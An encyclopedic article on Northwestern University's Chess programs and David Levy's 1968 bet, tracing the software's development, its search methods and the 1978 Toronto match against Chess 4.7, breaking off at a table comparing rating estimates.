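# The Northwestern University chess programs and David Levy's bet against Chess 4.7

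## The bet of 1968 and the program that came to test it

Chess was a series of computer programs that students at Northwestern University, in Evanston, Illinois, began writing in 1968. Chess 3.0 won the first United States championship for computers in 1970, and Chess 4.6 won the world championship for computers in 1977. A year later its successor, Chess 4.7, played a match in Toronto against David Levy, an International Master (the international chess title below grandmaster). Levy had bet a group of artificial intelligence researchers that no program would beat him within ten years of August 1968. He won the match 3½ to 1½ and with it the bet.

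Unlike most forecasts about artificial intelligence, Levy's bet had a date and a sum of money attached. Because the programmers kept entering tournaments, there is also a fair record of how strong their programs were during the bet.

### The party in Edinburgh

Donald Michie, who ran the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at the University of Edinburgh, held a workshop there every summer for people in the field. In 1968 he invited Levy, who had just won his first Scottish championship. Levy was teaching undergraduates to program in the computer science department at Glasgow and was thinking about a doctorate on computer chess.

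Levy himself gives the fullest account in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). At one of Michie's parties, Levy was sitting next to John McCarthy of Stanford, a leading figure in artificial intelligence. McCarthy proposed a game of chess and lost. He granted that Levy was the better player, but said he was sure that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years.

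Levy thought this was nonsense, and he had some evidence. A few weeks earlier, at a conference in Edinburgh, he had easily beaten a program that Alan Kotok had written in the early 1960s. He offered to bet McCarthy £500, more than half his annual pay of £895, and did not really expect him to accept. McCarthy called across to Michie, who was sitting nearby, and Michie asked for half of the bet. They shook hands on it but never wrote down the terms, which were that Levy would win if no program had defeated him by the end of August 1978.

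The stake grew over the next six years, largely because Levy kept inviting people to join. At a later workshop, probably the one in 1969, he met Seymour Papert, who was even more dismissive of his chances than the first two and offered to bet on five years instead of ten. Levy replied that this would be unfair to Papert and accepted a £250 bet on the original terms. Ed Kozdrowicki, who co-wrote the chess program COKO, bet another £250 a year or two later, after talking to Levy at one of the American computer championships, where Levy was the master of ceremonies. In about 1974, Michie telephoned to ask to raise his share from £250 to £500. He also wanted a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program that Michie had developed or helped to develop. Levy accepted both. McCarthy, Papert and Kozdrowicki had now bet £250 each and Michie £500, for a total of £1,250.

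The stake in 1968 was £500, though the total of £1,250 is sometimes given instead. Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, add to the confusion by converting the original £500 into $1,250, so the same number appears in pounds for the total and in dollars for the original stake.

What exactly had Levy bet on? With no document, the answer has to come from what people said and did. The Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* gives the condition as no program beating him "in a tournament match", meaning a series of games at tournament speed. That is different from never losing a game. A clearly weaker player will still take the odd game from a stronger one, and ten years of exhibitions would have given the programs plenty of chances. The conduct of the other side points to a match as well. In March 1977, as Frey, in *CHESS 4.5*, relates, it was Michie who tried to arrange an official match between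 Levy and the Northwestern program to settle the matter. (Peter Frey was a colleague of the programmers at Northwestern, and his appendices to their work are the best record of its results.)

Accounts also differ on what McCarthy and Michie had predicted. In both of Levy's, they forecast only a program that could beat him. In another version, in print by December 1978, the two professors agreed that a computer would be *world champion* within ten years, and Levy answered that no computer would even beat him in a tournament-style match.

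Levy gave his accounts 14 and 37 years after the party, and he had won the bet. But he was there, and his accounts agree with each other. The other version is earlier but second-hand, and in it Levy stakes the whole £1,250 at the workshop, which cannot be right if Papert and Kozdrowicki joined later. Levy's version seems safer, because he is unlikely to have misremembered the sentence that provoked him into risking half a year's salary. The choice between the versions makes no difference to the bet itself, since in both the money depended on Levy's defeat and not on the world title, but it does affect how wrong McCarthy and Michie were.

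### How a program looks ahead, and what a rating means

The programs of 1968 followed a plan that the American mathematician Claude Shannon had set out in 1949. Such a program lists every legal move in the position, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on. One move by one side is called a *ply*, so a search of six ply covers three moves by each player. When the search reaches its set depth, a formula called the *evaluation function* scores the position. Most of the score comes from material, commonly counted as 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for the queen. The formula adds smaller amounts for factors such as how freely the pieces can move and how safe the king is.

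The program then works backwards from those scores, choosing the best move on its own turns and assuming that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose one move captures a pawn but allows the opponent to take a rook. The first ply gains 1 and the second loses 5, so the move is worth −4. If the opponent's best reply to a quiet move wins no material, the quiet move is worth 0, and the program plays it instead.

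Searching ahead is difficult because the number of positions grows so quickly. A typical middlegame position offers about 35 legal moves, so searching two ply means examining some 1,200 positions, four ply about 1.5 million, and six ply nearly 2 billion. Shannon distinguished two types of program for dealing with this. Type A searches every legal move to a fixed depth, which is known as *full-width* or brute-force search. Type B is *selective* and searches only a few plausible moves at each point. It can look further ahead for the same effort, but if it discards the right move at the start, it will miss that move however deep it searches.

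Programmers had ways to skip lines that could not affect the choice of move, so each extra ply multiplied the computing time by much less than 35. Newborn (2020), in *Pitting Computers Against Each Other . . . in Chess*, puts the factor at about four. At that rate, a computer 1,000 times faster searches about five ply deeper. Programs could therefore improve through either better programming or faster computers.

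Chess players measure strength by *rating*, a number computed from results against other rated players. Only the difference between two ratings means anything. If one player stands *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is roughly

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three points out of four, and one rated 400 above about ten out of eleven. The United States Chess Federation (USCF) sorts players into bands of 200 rating points. Class C runs from 1400 to 1599, class B from 1600 to 1799 and class A from 1800 to 1999. Experts are rated from 2000 to 2199, and masters start at 2200. Newborn describes 1600 as the level of a good high school player, and the grandmasters in Frey's records are rated around 2500.

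Levy recalled that his international rating in 1978 was about 2360 or 2370. American ratings ran roughly 150 points higher for the same player, so he estimated his rating at about 2510 on the American scale, which the Northwestern programs used.

### From Chess 3.0 to Chess 4.7

Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen, two engineering students, started the first version in their spare time in the spring of 1968, a few months before the party in Edinburgh. David Slate, a physics graduate student who was writing his own chess program, joined them in 1969. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, Gorlen left the team in 1970, and Slate and Atkin were the main authors from then on.

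Their first public success came that year at the United States Computer Chess Championship, a tournament only for computers. Monty Newborn and Tony Marsland organised it at the annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in New York. Six programs entered, including COKO. The favourite was J. Biit, by Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion. It ran on a considerably more powerful computer than Northwestern's. Chess 3.0 beat J. Biit in the second round and won all three of its games.

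The programs of 1970 were weak. ChessBase puts their rating at roughly 1400, and by Newborn's account the chess players at the event treated them as a joke. Mac Hack, the program with the best reputation, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had a rating of about 1600, but it did not take part. Levy had good reason to be confident in the early years of the bet, since he was roughly a thousand points ahead on those numbers.

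Northwestern won again in 1971 and 1972 with a program that still used selective search. In a passage reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki, Slate and Atkin rated its last version, Chess 3.6, as a low class C player and compared it to a dinosaur. In 1973 they discarded it and wrote a new program, Chess 4.0, which searched full-width. It won the American title that August, a few months after the rewrite and with very little testing.

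At the first world championship for computers, in Stockholm in 1974, Chess 4.0 lost in the second round to CHAOS, another American program. The Soviet program Kaissa won all four of its games and the title. Schaeffer, in *CHESS*, lists Chess 4.0 as tied on three points with CHAOS and a Canadian program, Ribbit, while the Computer History Museum's *Rubin and Slate at 1st World Computer Chess Championship in Stockholm* gives it third place. Ribbit then took the American title from Chess 4.0. Northwestern won the title back in Minneapolis in October 1975, winning all four games. It was Northwestern's fifth title in six years, according to Newborn's *Summary of the ACM Sixth U.S. Computer Chess Championship*.

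Halfway through the bet and beyond, the program was usually the best chess program, but chess programs were still weak. Frey describes the early 1970s as a time of high expectations and relatively little progress. Results against other programs could not show much about Levy's chances, so the program had to play people to test them.

Slate and Atkin entered Chess 4.5 in the class B section of the Paul Masson American Chess Championships, held in California on July 24 and 25, 1976. It beat all five of its opponents, who were rated between 1693 and 1784. Frey reports that nobody was more surprised than Slate and Atkin, who had always maintained that the program was about class C. One of the losers called it the "strongest 1572 player that he had ever seen". A player whose true strength was 1572 would expect about 1½ points from five such games, so the program's old rating was clearly far too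 low. It is harder to say by how much, because a perfect score sets no upper limit on the estimate of a player's strength. Slate (2020) still called the result impressive.

Frey states that the program was the same version that had played in Minneapolis in 1975, and that in 1976 it moved to a more powerful computer, a large Control Data Cyber 170 system. If so, the tournament was close to a test of speed alone. In his report on Minneapolis, however, Newborn calls the 1975 program Chess 4.4 and says it ran on a CYBER 175, which was one of the 170 series. Frey was closer to the team and is probably right about the version, but the jump in hardware may have been smaller than he implies.

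In February 1977, Chess 4.5, now running on a CYBER 176, entered the 84th Minnesota Open. It faced stronger opponents this time, experts and strong class A players, and won the tournament. (Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* places the win in 1976 and credits it to the next version, but Frey prints a game from the tournament with its date.) Frey counts that game, against Charles Fenner, rated 2016, among the best any computer had played. Fenner offered a draw after White's 24th move. The program declined, and Fenner resigned eight moves later.

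Frey writes that only a year earlier, very few informed people would have bet on a program holding its own against anyone rated above 2000. Levy began to take the challenge seriously at this point. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as writing that, until 1977, none of the programs had been good enough to make a formal match worth playing. In April 1977, he beat Chess 4.5 in a challenge game.

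Slate and Atkin revised the program over the spring and summer, renamed it Chess 4.6, and entered it in the second world championship, held in Toronto in August 1977. Sixteen programs from eight countries took part, and Chess 4.6 won all four of its games. Its much-anticipated game against Kaissa did not take place in the tournament, because Kaissa lost in the first round to Duchess, a program from Duke University, and never caught up enough to be paired with the leader. The organisers arranged an exhibition game between Chess 4.6 and Kaissa afterwards, which Chess 4.6 won in 45 moves.

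In the spring before the match with Levy, the program scored 5–0 at the Twin Cities Open in Minnesota, though the one opponent whose game Frey prints, Bill Elger, was rated only 1668. Then on May 6, 1978, it beat Walter Browne, the reigning United States champion, who was rated 2547. Browne was playing 44 opponents at once in a simultaneous exhibition, while the computer had longer than usual for its moves and spent more than eight minutes on several of them. It was a good game, and Browne had expected to win it, but it is weak evidence that the program could have beaten him, or Levy, one on one. The program had already beaten a grandmaster in fast chess, where people blunder more.

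By that summer the program had a tournament rating of 2030 from 31 games, which made it an expert. The rating may have understated its strength, since earlier versions had presumably played some of those games. It was nearly 500 points below Levy's own estimate of his American rating, and under the rating formula a player with that advantage is expected to score about 94% of the available points. Even if the program was 200 points stronger than its rating, Levy would expect to score more than four points in a five-game match.

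In July 1978 Frey still expected Levy to face a newer program, Chess 5.0, which Slate was writing entirely in Fortran and hoped to run on a Cray-1, one of the most powerful computers in the world. But Slate and Atkin went to Toronto at the end of August with Chess 4.7, which ran on the CYBER 176 and was connected to the match by telephone.

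## How Chess 4.x chose a move

### Why Slate and Atkin started again

Chess 3.6, the last of the selective programs, used the same evaluation function to choose the few moves it examined and to score the positions at the end of the search. In a passage that the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces, Slate and Atkin wrote that this function was just adequate to produce reasonable-looking moves most of the time and to avoid losing pieces to threats one or two moves deep.

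Good moves often look bad at first. A queen sacrifice that forces checkmate loses nine points of material on the first ply, so a crude formula will rank it near the bottom. A selective program then discards it and never finds the mate. In *Computer Chess and Search* (1991), Marsland quotes Slate and Atkin as calling this risk "the major design problem in selective search".

A better formula might have helped, but the code was so messy that it was hard even to find the evaluation function in the listing. In 1973, a suggestion from Frey prompted Slate and Atkin to give up selective search. They admitted that full-width search was "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". Because it never leaves out a move, the program spends most of its time on moves that no competent player would consider.

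Slate and Atkin described the new program in 1977, in a chapter for a book that Frey edited. They had written it in assembly language, the individual instructions of the machine, because they wanted complete control over what the computer did. The listing survives as the Computer History Museum's *Chess 4.6 source code* (1977). They divided the program into modules and put all the chess judgement in one of them, Evalu8.

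### The book and the list of moves

At the start of a game, the program played from an opening book. Wall (2020) reports in *CHESS x.x Chess Program* that Chess 4.0's book held 5,000 positions. In the April 1977 game against Levy, Chess 4.5 took its first nine moves from the book. An opponent could force the program out of its book earlier by playing an unusual move. When grandmaster Michael Stean answered its king's pawn opening with a modest queenside move, the program had to start calculating on move two.

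Once out of the book, the program needed a list of legal moves for the position on the board and for every position in its search. It stored positions as *bitboards*. A bitboard is a row of 64 bits, one for each square, that record whether something is true of that square, such as whether a black knight is on it. Computers combine rows of bits very quickly. If one bitboard marks the squares that a knight attacks and another marks the enemy pieces, the bits set in both mark the captures open to that knight.

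Chess 4.5 kept two tables of these bitboards and generated most of its moves from them. For each square, the first table listed the squares attacked by the piece standing there, and the second listed the locations of all the pieces attacking that square. In the Chessprogramming wiki's example, a black rook on e8 and a black knight on f6 attack e4, while a white rook on e1 and a white pawn on d3 defend it. The entry for e4 in the second table would have the bits for those four pieces' squares set. The program updated the tables after each move instead of rebuilding them.

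### Skipping what cannot matter

The program searched one ply deep, then two, then three, and continued until its time ran out, a method called *iterative deepening*. Each search repeated the work of the one before, but the repetition was worthwhile because of how the program avoided most of the work of searching.

In the earlier example, once the program has scored the quiet move at 0 and found the reply that takes the rook, it can drop the pawn capture without looking at the other replies. One of them may be even better for the opponent, but the capture is already worse than the quiet move. This method is called *alpha-beta*, after the two limits it keeps: the score one side is already sure of getting and the score the other side can already hold it to. It finds the same score as a full search. Marsland, following a 1975 paper by Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore, traces the idea to the MIT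 group of John McCarthy, who was one of those betting against Levy.

The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had examined 34 harmless replies before the one that takes the rook, it would have saved nothing. Chess 4.5 therefore tried to examine the strongest replies first. It stored *killer moves*, the two moves at each level of the search that had most often refuted other lines. If the opponent is threatening checkmate, for example, the mating move refutes nearly every move that ignores the threat, so trying it first lets the program reject those moves quickly. Captures are also good candidates. In 1978–79, Atkin and Frey published a separate teaching program with structures like those of Chess 4.x. It tried captures first, then killers, then everything else, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Chess 0.5*.

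Chess 4.x also used a *transposition table* to reuse search results when different move orders led to the same position. For example, White can move the king's pawn and then a knight, or the knight and then the pawn, and reach the same position if Black's replies are the same. For each position it stored, the table held a score, the best move found and the depth of the search that produced them. When the position came up again and the stored search was deep enough, the program used the score and searched no further. If the stored search was too shallow, the program could still try the stored move first.

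A five-ply search left a table full of good first guesses for the six-ply search. According to Marsland, early experimenters were surprised to find that the whole series often took less time than a single search to the same depth. Even without that saving, the earlier searches together would add only about a third to the work of the last one, if each ply multiplies the work by four, as Newborn estimated.

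Slate and Atkin also used the score from each search to speed up the next. They set the two limits to "a window only a few pawns wide" around that score, which let the program cut off anything far better or far worse almost at once. If the true score fell outside the window, the program had to search again with wider limits. Marsland notes that this typically happened when one side was winning or losing material, when a more thorough search was worthwhile.

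### How deep it could go

Knuth and Moore worked out how much alpha-beta can save. If there are *W* legal moves in every position and the program always tries the best one first, a search of *D* ply has to score only

*W*^⌈*D*/2⌉ + *W*^⌊*D*/2⌋ − 1

end positions, where the brackets round *D*/2 up and down to whole numbers. To prove that its chosen move is worth at least a certain score, the program needs only one good move at each of its own turns, but must consider every reply. Over six ply the opponent has three turns, which gives *W*³ positions. To prove that nothing else is better, it must consider all its own moves but needs only one good reply to each, which gives another *W*³. One line of play belongs to both proofs, so the formula subtracts 1.

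Slate and Frey report that Chess 4.7 examined an average of 3,600 positions a second on the CYBER 176. The table applies that speed to positions with 35 legal moves.

| Depth | End positions in all | Time | End positions with perfect alpha-beta | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ply | 52.5 million | 4 hours | 44,099 | 12 seconds |
| 6 ply | 1.84 billion | 5.9 days | 85,749 | 24 seconds |
| 7 ply | 64.3 billion | 207 days | 1,543,499 | 7 minutes |
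| 8 ply | 2.25 trillion | 20 years | 3,001,249 | 14 minutes |

In the serious games from 1977 and 1978 that Frey prints, the program averaged roughly 100 to 160 seconds a move, enough time to examine 360,000 to 576,000 positions. That is four to seven times as many as a perfect six-ply search needs, but well short of what a seven-ply search needs.

No real alpha-beta search is perfect, because the program can't always know the best move in advance. The speed figure also includes intermediate positions and those in the extensions described below. The transposition table had the opposite effect, since it let the program skip some of the end positions that the formula counts. Six ply is therefore a reasonable figure for an ordinary middlegame position, and the printed record of a December 1978 game shows Chess 4.7 completing a six-ply search. The program could search deeper in endgames, where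 there are fewer moves. With ten legal moves a turn, perfect alpha-beta needs only 19,999 end positions for eight ply.

Wolfram Runkel's magazine article of July 1978, translated in Friedel's *1978* (2019), gives a much lower figure of 100,000 variations in three minutes. At 3,600 positions a second, the program would examine 648,000 in that time. Runkel may have been counting whole lines of play rather than positions. Slate's figure is the better one to use because he wrote the program.

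### Scoring the last position

A search that stops at six ply can stop in the middle of an exchange. If the last move is a queen taking a defended pawn, the program counts a pawn gained, although the opponent is about to take the queen. Chess 4.x therefore continued with a *quiescence search*, which followed captures and some checks until the position was calm. It then applied the evaluation function.

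The teaching program has an evaluation routine that is also called EVALU8, and its formula shows how Chess 4.x might have combined material with the smaller terms:

score = material + (*aP* + *bM* + *cH* + *dR* + *eK*) / 64

*P* stands for pawn structure, *M* for the mobility of the knights and bishops, *H* for the mobility of the rooks and queens, *R* for the placing of the rooks and *K* for the safety of the king. Each is White's total minus Black's, and the lowercase letters are weights that the programmer chooses. Mobility is a count of attacks, which a program with attack tables can get with almost no extra computation. The routine skips the other terms if material plus the largest positional score so far could not make a move worth choosing. Chess 4.x may have used different terms or weights, since the teaching program was much simpler.

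For Chess 4.6, Slate and Atkin increased the weight on king safety, added more checking moves to the quiescence search and made the transposition table more efficient.

### Using the clock

A tournament player had two hours for 40 moves, an average of three minutes each, but some positions need far more time than others. If a program's search depth is fixed in advance, there is no way to know how long the search will take. Slate and Atkin adopted iterative deepening to solve this problem, before anyone knew how much it helped with the order of moves. Whenever time ran short, the program had a move ready from the last depth it had finished. In the April 1977 game against Levy, its calculated moves took from 46 seconds to almost 11 minutes.

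Chess 4.6 could also compute during the opponent's turn. It assumed the opponent would make the most likely move and worked on its reply. If the guess was right, it could answer quickly, and if not, it started afresh. When Slate's later program Nuchess played Belle, a chess computer from Bell Laboratories, in 1980, it correctly predicted 26 of Belle's 43 moves after the opening. The two programs were similar, though, and a human opponent was presumably harder to predict.

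### Beyond the last ply

The program can account for events after the last ply only as far as its evaluation function gives some indication of them. Suppose the opponent has a pawn four moves from becoming a queen, and the program's king can catch it only by setting out at once. The pawn's moves fall on plies 2, 4, 6 and 8. A six-ply search ends with the pawn one step short of promotion and still counted as a pawn, so the king move may score no better than an idle one. If the program plays the idle move, the promotion comes within six plies on its next turn, when the king is too late to catch the pawn.

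A program can also make things worse by trying to avoid a loss. Marsland gives a position in which a bishop is bound to win Black's queen. Black can block the bishop's path with one pawn after another, and the bishop takes each in turn. Each pawn uses up two ply, so after four pawns an eight-ply search ends with the queen still on the board. The program counts a loss of four points, but Black will actually lose the queen as well as the four pawns. Marsland calls this the *horizon effect* and says that all programs had this problem, though a better quiescence search made it less common.

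The same limit prevented the program from making long plans. At each turn it looked for the move that led to the best score within its search depth, and it kept no goal from one move to the next. Levy's strategy in Toronto depended on this weakness.

Other programs had the same problem. In 1979 Duchess, Duke University's program, reached an endgame against CHAOS with two extra pawns, then moved its pieces back and forth for about 60 moves over roughly six hours. Frey describes a simple winning plan: advance one pawn, bring the king over to take Black's last pawns, and promote another pawn on the far side. Few club players would have trouble with this, but Frey points out that it required a much deeper search than any program of the time could manage.

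### Blitz and Belle

The program may have done so well at blitz because human players can plan less when they have less time for each move. These games had special rules because the computer could not move the pieces itself. The human had five minutes for the whole game. The program was set to average five seconds a move and lost if it had not given or announced checkmate by move 60, so it also had about five minutes in total.

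Chess 4.6 beat Stean, rated 2485, under these rules in London on September 18, 1977, with Levy moving the pieces for the program. According to the notes in Friedel's translation, Stean had the better position after 20 moves, when the program's queen was out of play, but then chose a risky exchange of attacks. "This computer is a genius!" he said a few moves later, and he resigned on move 39. Levy also lost two fast games to Chess 4.6. By the summer of 1978, the program had a performance rating of 2450 at speed chess, compared with a tournament rating of 2030.

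The gap of 420 points probably arose more because people play worse at blitz than because of anything in the program. Five seconds was about a twentieth of the time the program often used for a move in a tournament, so by Newborn's factor of four per ply, it searched only about two ply less deeply at blitz. It still found every short tactical trick within that depth, and a grandmaster with five seconds a move allowed many more of them. The blitz results were therefore a poor guide to a match at two hours for 40 moves.

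A game against Belle on December 3, 1978, three months after the Toronto match, was a more direct test of Chess 4.7's speed. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon had built Belle with special circuits for chess, and it examined about 5,000 positions a second. Both programs relied on full-width search, and Belle won the game, which was part of the North American computer championship in Washington.

The printed records of Chess 4.7's loss to Belle show that on its 20th move it completed a six-ply search, which quiescence extended to eight, and predicted the next seven moves exactly. It scored the position after those moves as only slightly worse for itself, though Belle's attack there was overwhelming. On its 21st move it could have won by force with a pawn capture that left three white pieces under attack, but it searched for 888 seconds without completing eight ply and took a bishop instead. It scored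 Belle as almost two pawns ahead on the next move and three and a half ahead on the move after that. Berliner, who annotated the game, called the 21st move, from the theoretical point of view, the worst that any version of the Northwestern program had ever played.

Slate and Frey wrote that Chess 4.7 had become "a victim of brute force". That seems too strong for this game. Belle was about 40% faster, but each extra ply takes four times as much searching, so the added speed was worth only a quarter of a ply. Belle had also just made a blunder that should have lost. But its builders kept increasing its speed advantage, and no general-purpose computer of the time could keep up. Chess 4.9 won the North American title back from Belle in October 1979, which was the last big success of the Chess 4.x series. Slate had by then begun writing Nuchess with William Blanchard. It searched only about 2,000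 positions a second but used more chess knowledge. At the 1980 world championship in Linz, Nuchess drew with a rebuilt Belle that was 80 times as fast.

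## The Toronto match of 1978

### Levy's method

Levy had worked out a way to exploit the limited depth of chess programs' search. As he explained in the Computer History Museum's oral history, he first checked for short tactical tricks, sequences of three, five or perhaps seven moves that would win material or do him serious harm. Once he had ruled those out, he could prepare for a stage of the game beyond the reach of the program's search. His moves often looked pointless when he made them. The program, which had no plan, would sometimes weaken its position or move a piece away from an area he wanted to enter later.

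Levy (1978), in his chess column for *The Spectator*, described his method as "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully". He preferred closed positions, in which the pawns block one another and few captures are possible, because accurate calculation matters less there. Michie, who had bet against him, later described the method in a passage printed in *The Spectator* (1989). He said that the program sooner or later drifts into a position that it can't recognise as lost, and that a stronger player with less experience of computers might be tempted to try some tactics before then and get lost in the complications.

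Levy played Chess 4.5 on April 1, 1977, at Carnegie-Mellon University in Pittsburgh, under rules that favoured him. According to the university's press release *Chess match* (1977), he could have a rematch if he lost or drew, but the program could not have one if he won. Hans Berliner, who was to provide commentary for the spectators, gave the program about one chance in ten. He considered its tactics worthy of a grandmaster but its strategy mediocre.

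Levy had Black and played the Sicilian Defence, in which Black answers the advance of White's king's pawn by moving the c-pawn two squares. White often gets a knight on d4 facing a black knight on c6 in this opening, and Levy had noticed that the Northwestern programs often exchanged these knights, which strong players avoid. The programs did so because Black then recaptures with the b-pawn, leaving the a-pawn isolated, with no pawn beside it to defend it. An isolated pawn is usually a weakness, but here it matters less than the additional pawns Black gets in the centre and the open file for a counterattack.

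Levy told this story in a 1979 interview with *Omni* magazine, excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. He said that he had deliberately played an inferior move to take the program out of its opening book, confident that it would then exchange knights. Frey's record of the game supports him. After nine moves from the book, Levy played 9...a6, and the program calculated for 70 seconds and exchanged. (In this notation a capital letter stands for a piece, with N for a knight, and a move without one is a pawn move. An x marks a capture, a + marks a check, and three dots mark a move by Black.)

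Levy then moved his other knight from f6 to d7, b6 and c8, and between these moves he put a bishop in front of his own king's pawn. Porter (1977), in *Explanation, please*, a letter to *The Spectator*, asked what Levy had been doing. Meanwhile, the program pushed its queenside pawns. It had earlier exchanged knights to give Levy a weak, isolated a-pawn, but an exchange that it began on move 27 left no white pawn able to stop that pawn. The a-pawn became a queen on move 41, more than 25 ply later. The program had to give up a rook for the new queen and resigned.

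### The other challenge matches

Levy played other challenge matches before Toronto, but the sources disagree about how many. BYTE (1978) lists two-game matches in late 1977 and early 1978 against Chess 4.6, Duchess, Kaissa and MIT's Mac Hack. *The history of computer chess part 5* counts only three matches. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Checkmate!' cried the robot* lists beaten challengers from Northwestern, MIT and the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, where Kaissa came from. In a 2005 interview with Newborn, Levy remembered the matches in Pittsburgh and at MIT but did not think he had ever played Kaissa, though Newborn believed he had.

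Levy's earlier opponents were most likely Chess 4.5, Kaissa and Mac Hack. Only BYTE includes Duchess, and the match it reports against Chess 4.6 may be the Pittsburgh game with the wrong version and date. In all the published accounts, Levy won every match.

Levy also played the Northwestern program in less formal games. In October 1975 it was one of several programs he played at once in Minneapolis, before an audience of several hundred, according to Creative Computing (1977). In Detroit he played against Slate and Chess 4.7 working as a team. He recalled winning quite easily, but was not sure whether that was before or after Toronto.

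### A glass booth and a deadline

The match took place at the Canadian National Exhibition, a large annual fair in Toronto, from August 26 to September 4, 1978. Levy had raised money from the exhibition, which paid fees to him and to Slate and Atkin. He played in a dinner suit inside a soundproofed glass booth, next to three bowling lanes and a fencing display. An open telephone line connected the booth to the CYBER 176 in Arden Hills, Minnesota. Magnetic switches under the board's squares detected his moves, and lights showed the program's replies. J. R. Douglas, who wrote BYTE's report, and David Cahlander of Control Data spent most of a week getting the equipment across the border and testing the line.

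The match was to have six games. Levy needed only three points, because a tied match would leave him undefeated. Most of the experts there expected him to win the first three games and end the match.

By Levy's account the bet ran only to the end of August, but the players took a break of almost a week after the second game and resumed on September 2, so three of the five games fell after the deadline. Frey wrote that Levy would collect if no program had beaten him by September 1978, and Carnegie-Mellon University gave the limit as August, but neither date covers the whole match. Nobody had written the terms down, and both sides seem to have been content with a match that began around the tenth anniversary of the bet. The extra days could only help Levy's opponents, because when August ended he led 1½ to ½ and no program had beaten him in a match. He could have claimed the money then, but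 he treated the September games as part of the bet. In his column he wrote that after the third game he still needed half a point to win the bet.

### The first game

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* gives the moves of all five games. In the first, Levy had White and began quietly, keeping his pieces on the first three ranks. On move 11 the program put a knight on g4, apparently without a definite plan. Levy thought for 510 seconds, then attacked the knight with the pawn move 12.h3. The program replied 12...Nxe3, giving up the knight for a pawn.

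Levy's long think had helped the program find this move, because it kept calculating during his turn. At 3,600 positions a second, it could examine about 1.8 million positions in that time, roughly four times as many as it usually examined for a move. That was enough to search about one ply deeper.

After Levy took the knight, 13...Qg5 attacked two pawns near his king. The program's queen captured one of them with check, and its bishop then attacked a rook that could not move without exposing the king. When the exchanges ended on move 18, the program had a rook and two pawns for a bishop and a knight. That put it one point ahead by the usual piece values, and Levy's king had lost most of its cover. He said later that he would have resigned at once if a human master had played the sacrifice against him.

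Levy played on because he expected to outmanoeuvre the program in the endgame. By move 34 each side had a rook and one minor piece (a bishop for Levy, a knight for the program), and the program was three pawns ahead. A competent human player would expect to win with that advantage, but Levy wrote that the program tied itself up in knots. It moved its rook to and fro while he won back pawns and pushed his own towards promotion. The program had to give up its remaining pieces to stop them, which left it with two pawns against a bishop. The bishop could hold both pawns, so the players agreed a draw.

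### Two quiet wins

In game 2 Levy had Black and played the Sicilian again. On move 8 the program exchanged knights on c6, as it had in Pittsburgh 16 months earlier. It then moved its remaining knight to a4, back to c3 and on to d1 on three successive moves. Levy meanwhile placed a bishop where it prevented the program from castling on the kingside, the usual way to bring the king to safety. On move 19 the program moved its queen away to take a pawn. Levy's other bishop took the knight on d1, and the program had to recapture with its king, which never reached safety. On move 34 the program had to give up its queen for a rook to avoid checkmate.

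Levy had White in the third game and opened with his c-pawn, the English Opening. This let him play the Sicilian with the colours reversed and an extra move. In the Sicilian he aimed for an endgame with a particular pawn structure, a plan he knew well from years of playing it. The program again exchanged knights early, and Levy's recapture opened the b-file for his rooks. On move 12 the program pushed its b-pawn to b5, where it became a target. Levy exchanged queens on move 20, doubled his rooks on the b-file and attacked the pawn with his own a-pawn. One rook broke through on move 30, and by move 38 he had a pawn one square from becoming a queen. The program lost without making any obvious blunder. Levy now led 2½ to ½.

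### The Smash-Crash Gambit

The two teams were on friendly terms and stayed in the same hotel. In the evenings they went to Yonge Street, where Josef Smolij, a local speed-chess champion, gave 50-cent lessons on upturned milk cartons. His speciality was the Greco Counter-Gambit, which he called the Smash-Crash Gambit. Black answers 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 with 2...f5, offering a pawn and exposing the king in return for active pieces. Only hours before game 4, during a session with Smolij, Levy decided to play it.

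With a comfortable lead, Levy wanted to see what would happen if he ignored strategy and fought the program at what it did best, calculating forced lines. He considered the opening unsound.

The program won a pawn on move 3 and exchanged queens on move 8, which left Levy's king stuck in the centre. He built an attack with both rooks on the h-file, but the program defended accurately and exchanged enough pieces to end it. By move 47 the program had four pawns to Levy's two.

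At that point Chess 4.7 seemed about to lose a piece. Levy's king threatened to capture its rook on d8, and a black rook and bishop were attacking its bishop on f2, which only the white king defended. The masters watching, including Bruce Amos of Canada and the 14-year-old Joel Benjamin, thought White had to lose material. They had missed 48.Bh4+, which moved the bishop to safety, gave check and protected the rook. The bishop now attacked along the diagonal from h4 through the king on e7 to d8, so the king would still be in check if it took the rook.

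This is hard for people to see because the king seems to block the bishop's path to the rook. It was routine for the program because the bishop check came only five ply into the line that began with its 46th move, well within its normal search. After the check, the program's pawns advanced together, and Levy resigned after 56 moves. Smolij complained that his gambit was for use against people, not machines.

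### The fifth game

Levy still needed half a point and went back to his method, opening with the c-pawn again and waiting. Between moves 10 and 20 the program moved its queen seven times, from b6 to c5, b5, a6, a5, c5 and finally a7, where Levy's advanced a-pawn kept it out of play. Levy's bishop moves, through b2, c3, e1 and d2 to e3, looked equally idle, but from e3 the bishop attacked the squares around the program's queen.

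The a-pawn captured on b6 on move 34, and Levy's rook entered on a7 two moves later. On move 40 he offered his queen with check, regained a queen on the next move and came out a bishop ahead. The program's operators resigned. Levy had won the match 3½ to 1½, so there was no sixth game. He thought most players would have trouble telling from the moves which side was the computer.

### How strong was Chess 4.7?

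By Levy's estimate of his own rating, he was 480 points ahead of the program before the match, so his expected score was 4.7 points from five games. He scored 3½, which corresponds to a rating gap of only 147 points. The table compares these figures with two others.

| Basis for the gap | Gap | Program's rating if Levy's was 2510 | Levy's expected score from five games |
|---|---|---|---|
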